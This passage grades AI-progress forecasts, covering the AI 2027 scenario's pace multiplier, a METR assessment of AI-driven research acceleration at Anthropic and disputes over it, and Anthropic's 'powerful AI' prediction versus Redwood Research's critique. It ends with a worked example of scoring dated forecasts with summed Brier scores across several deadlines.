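The most serious weakness of a multiplier is that it can fit almost any outcome. If a scenario's events arrive at a tenth of the predicted pace, its supporters can report a multiplier of 0.1 and still defend the scenario. The remedy is to publish a probability distribution for the multiplier alongside the scenario, so that it can be scored with ordinary scoring rules. A forecaster who gave 80% to a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.3 would have missed an outcome of 0.65. A range of 0.4 to 1.3 would have included that outcome but committed the forecaster to much less.

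The team used its multiplier of 0.65 to make a new forecast. The end of 2027 is 33 months after the scenario's publication, and 33 divided by 0.65 is about 51 months, which gives mid-2029. The same calculation for the start of 2027 gives late 2027. The team therefore moved its forecast for the takeoff, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

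### The turn in November 2026

Those dates depended on the multiplier staying roughly constant, which no longer looked true by the end of the year. METR sent staff to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

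The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the redacted evidence adds.

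Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which they put five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 matches 80% of a doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

The 1.7 can't be compared directly with the scenario's figure, which has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The 1.9 applies only to software research, while the 1.7 applies to overall progress, which also depends on how much computing power goes into training. Cotra explains that if better software supplied half of past progress and its growth triples while the rest stays the same, total progress doubles. By the same arithmetic, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress needs software to improve about 2.4 times as fast, or about twice as fast if it supplied two thirds of past progress, and both figures are above 1.9.

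If reality had moved at 65% of the scenario's pace, November 2026 would have looked like the scenario's April 2026. Measured by the boost to research, it looked like the scenario's April 2027. In February, that measure had been among those behind the scenario.

The result also surprised the forecasters. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter. Even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Under the log score, the penalty when an event happens is 4.6 bits if the forecaster gave it a 4% chance, compared with 1 bit for a 50% chance.

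The February grade is still correct for the predictions it covered, because 74.5% on SWE-bench is a bad miss against 85%. But the inference from that grade to the dates of later events failed. A scenario in which progress speeds up further progress can run behind schedule at first and ahead of it soon afterwards, so an average over one early year is weak evidence about when later events will happen.

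Crediting the team for the scenario while ignoring its August model would also be wrong. The team published both a story in which this happened in 2027 and a model that gave it a very low probability of happening by November 2026. If graders can choose whichever turned out better, the team can hardly lose. A scoring rule can grade only the model, because the story gave no probability, and the model scored badly on this question. The story deserves credit for describing in 2025 a mechanism that many people dismissed, and for indicating roughly when it would start to matter.

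Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. By 10 November, all the update's authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the measurement supports so much. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more computing power to run experiments. If growth in that computing power doubled, a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli expects AI and computing power for experiments to matter about equally, so AI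 would account for a factor of 1.4 (the square root of two) in a doubling of the pace of progress, instead of 1.7.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls at Anthropic, in which people reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster, though he thinks the true effect is somewhat larger.

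The shape of the curve is in dispute too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's large Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out.

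These disagreements change the scenario's grade. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.4, software research is running between 1.6 and 1.8 times as fast as before, which is close to the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026. If the factor is 1.1, research is far behind the scenario. The scenario could be early, on time or late on its most important claim, depending on evidence that Anthropic has mostly withheld.

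### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic made a similar prediction in far less detail. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out long tasks on their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

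In a late 2025 critique, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated the chance of this at about 6%, mainly because the trends pointed to a later date. METR's long-run trend implied 50% horizons of 16 hours and 80% horizons of 3 hours at the end of 2026, far short of what automating a research company would require.

The critique still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but said a more precise one would have been better. Much of the critique fills in the missing details.

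- *Capability.* It took "powerful AI" to mean systems that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the large majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.
- *Deadline.* It counted the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.
- *Probability.* Anthropic had variously written that it "expects" such systems and that they "could" emerge, so Redwood Research assumed that it meant about 50%.

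With these additions, anyone can score the disagreement. If powerful AI arrives in time, Anthropic's 50% outscores Redwood Research's 6% by log₂(0.50/0.06), or 3.1 bits. If it doesn't, Redwood Research outscores Anthropic by log₂(0.94/0.50), or 0.9 bits. If Anthropic had meant 25%, the margins would be 2.1 and 0.3 bits. The critic's guess at Anthropic's probability can therefore change the size of the company's loss threefold.

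Mid-2027 is a long time to wait, so Redwood Research also worked out what Anthropic's view implied for 2026, using *AI 2027* as a template. That scenario reaches a comparable level of AI in September 2027. Redwood Research judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at the equivalent of its June 2025. The remaining 27 months of the scenario would have to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so events would have to take about 60% as long. The table shows some of the resulting milestones.

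| Date | If powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering |

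Redwood Research expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. Comparing near-term predictions like these is a good way to grade a distant forecast early, because the two views diverge widely within a year. Redwood Research also committed in advance to raising its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if the June row came true.

The evidence so far is awkward for both of them. METR's 80% horizon passed 3 hours in May, seven months before the date the trend implied. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's estimate is well above that. But the figures OpenAI and Google have published for their models' work on internal tasks amount to 80% horizons of around ten minutes, which is far short of a timeline in which AI completes nearly all tasks that take a few weeks by September. Anthropic's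 polls exceed the 5 in the September row, but they are informal and measure people's impressions. The prediction may still come true by July, but that would require a few months of very fast progress.

### Scoring a date that comes late

Suppose powerful AI arrives in early 2028. On the single question about mid-2027, Redwood Research would win and Anthropic would lose, although Anthropic's date would be off by less than a year. Under a yes-or-no question with one deadline, a forecast that is a few months early scores the same as one that is decades early.

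The solution is to ask about several deadlines and add up the Brier scores. This works like the threshold-weighted score, with dates as the thresholds, and the total is proper because the Brier score for each question is proper. The next table uses invented probabilities for two forecasters, one who expects powerful AI soon and one who expects it much later.

| Powerful AI by the middle of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
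|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 50% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Late forecaster | 6% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 35% |

If it arrives in early 2028, the early forecaster's squared errors add up to 0.41 and the late forecaster's to 2.36. The early forecaster has the larger error on the first deadline and the smaller error on the other four. If it hasn't arrived by the middle of 2031, the totals are 2.91 for the early forecaster and 0.26 for the late one, so the total error of a forecaster who keeps saying "soon" grows each year. The size of the penalty follows from the probabilities, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether "late" was close enough.

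The method also suits *AI 2027*, whose team has published dated forecasts since the scenario came out. Their November update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of even the earlier milestone, an AI that can replace human AI researchers, at somewhat under 50% for 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Several of these forecasters are publicly calling for a pause, so a grader has to settle in advance whether one would cancel the question or count as a miss.
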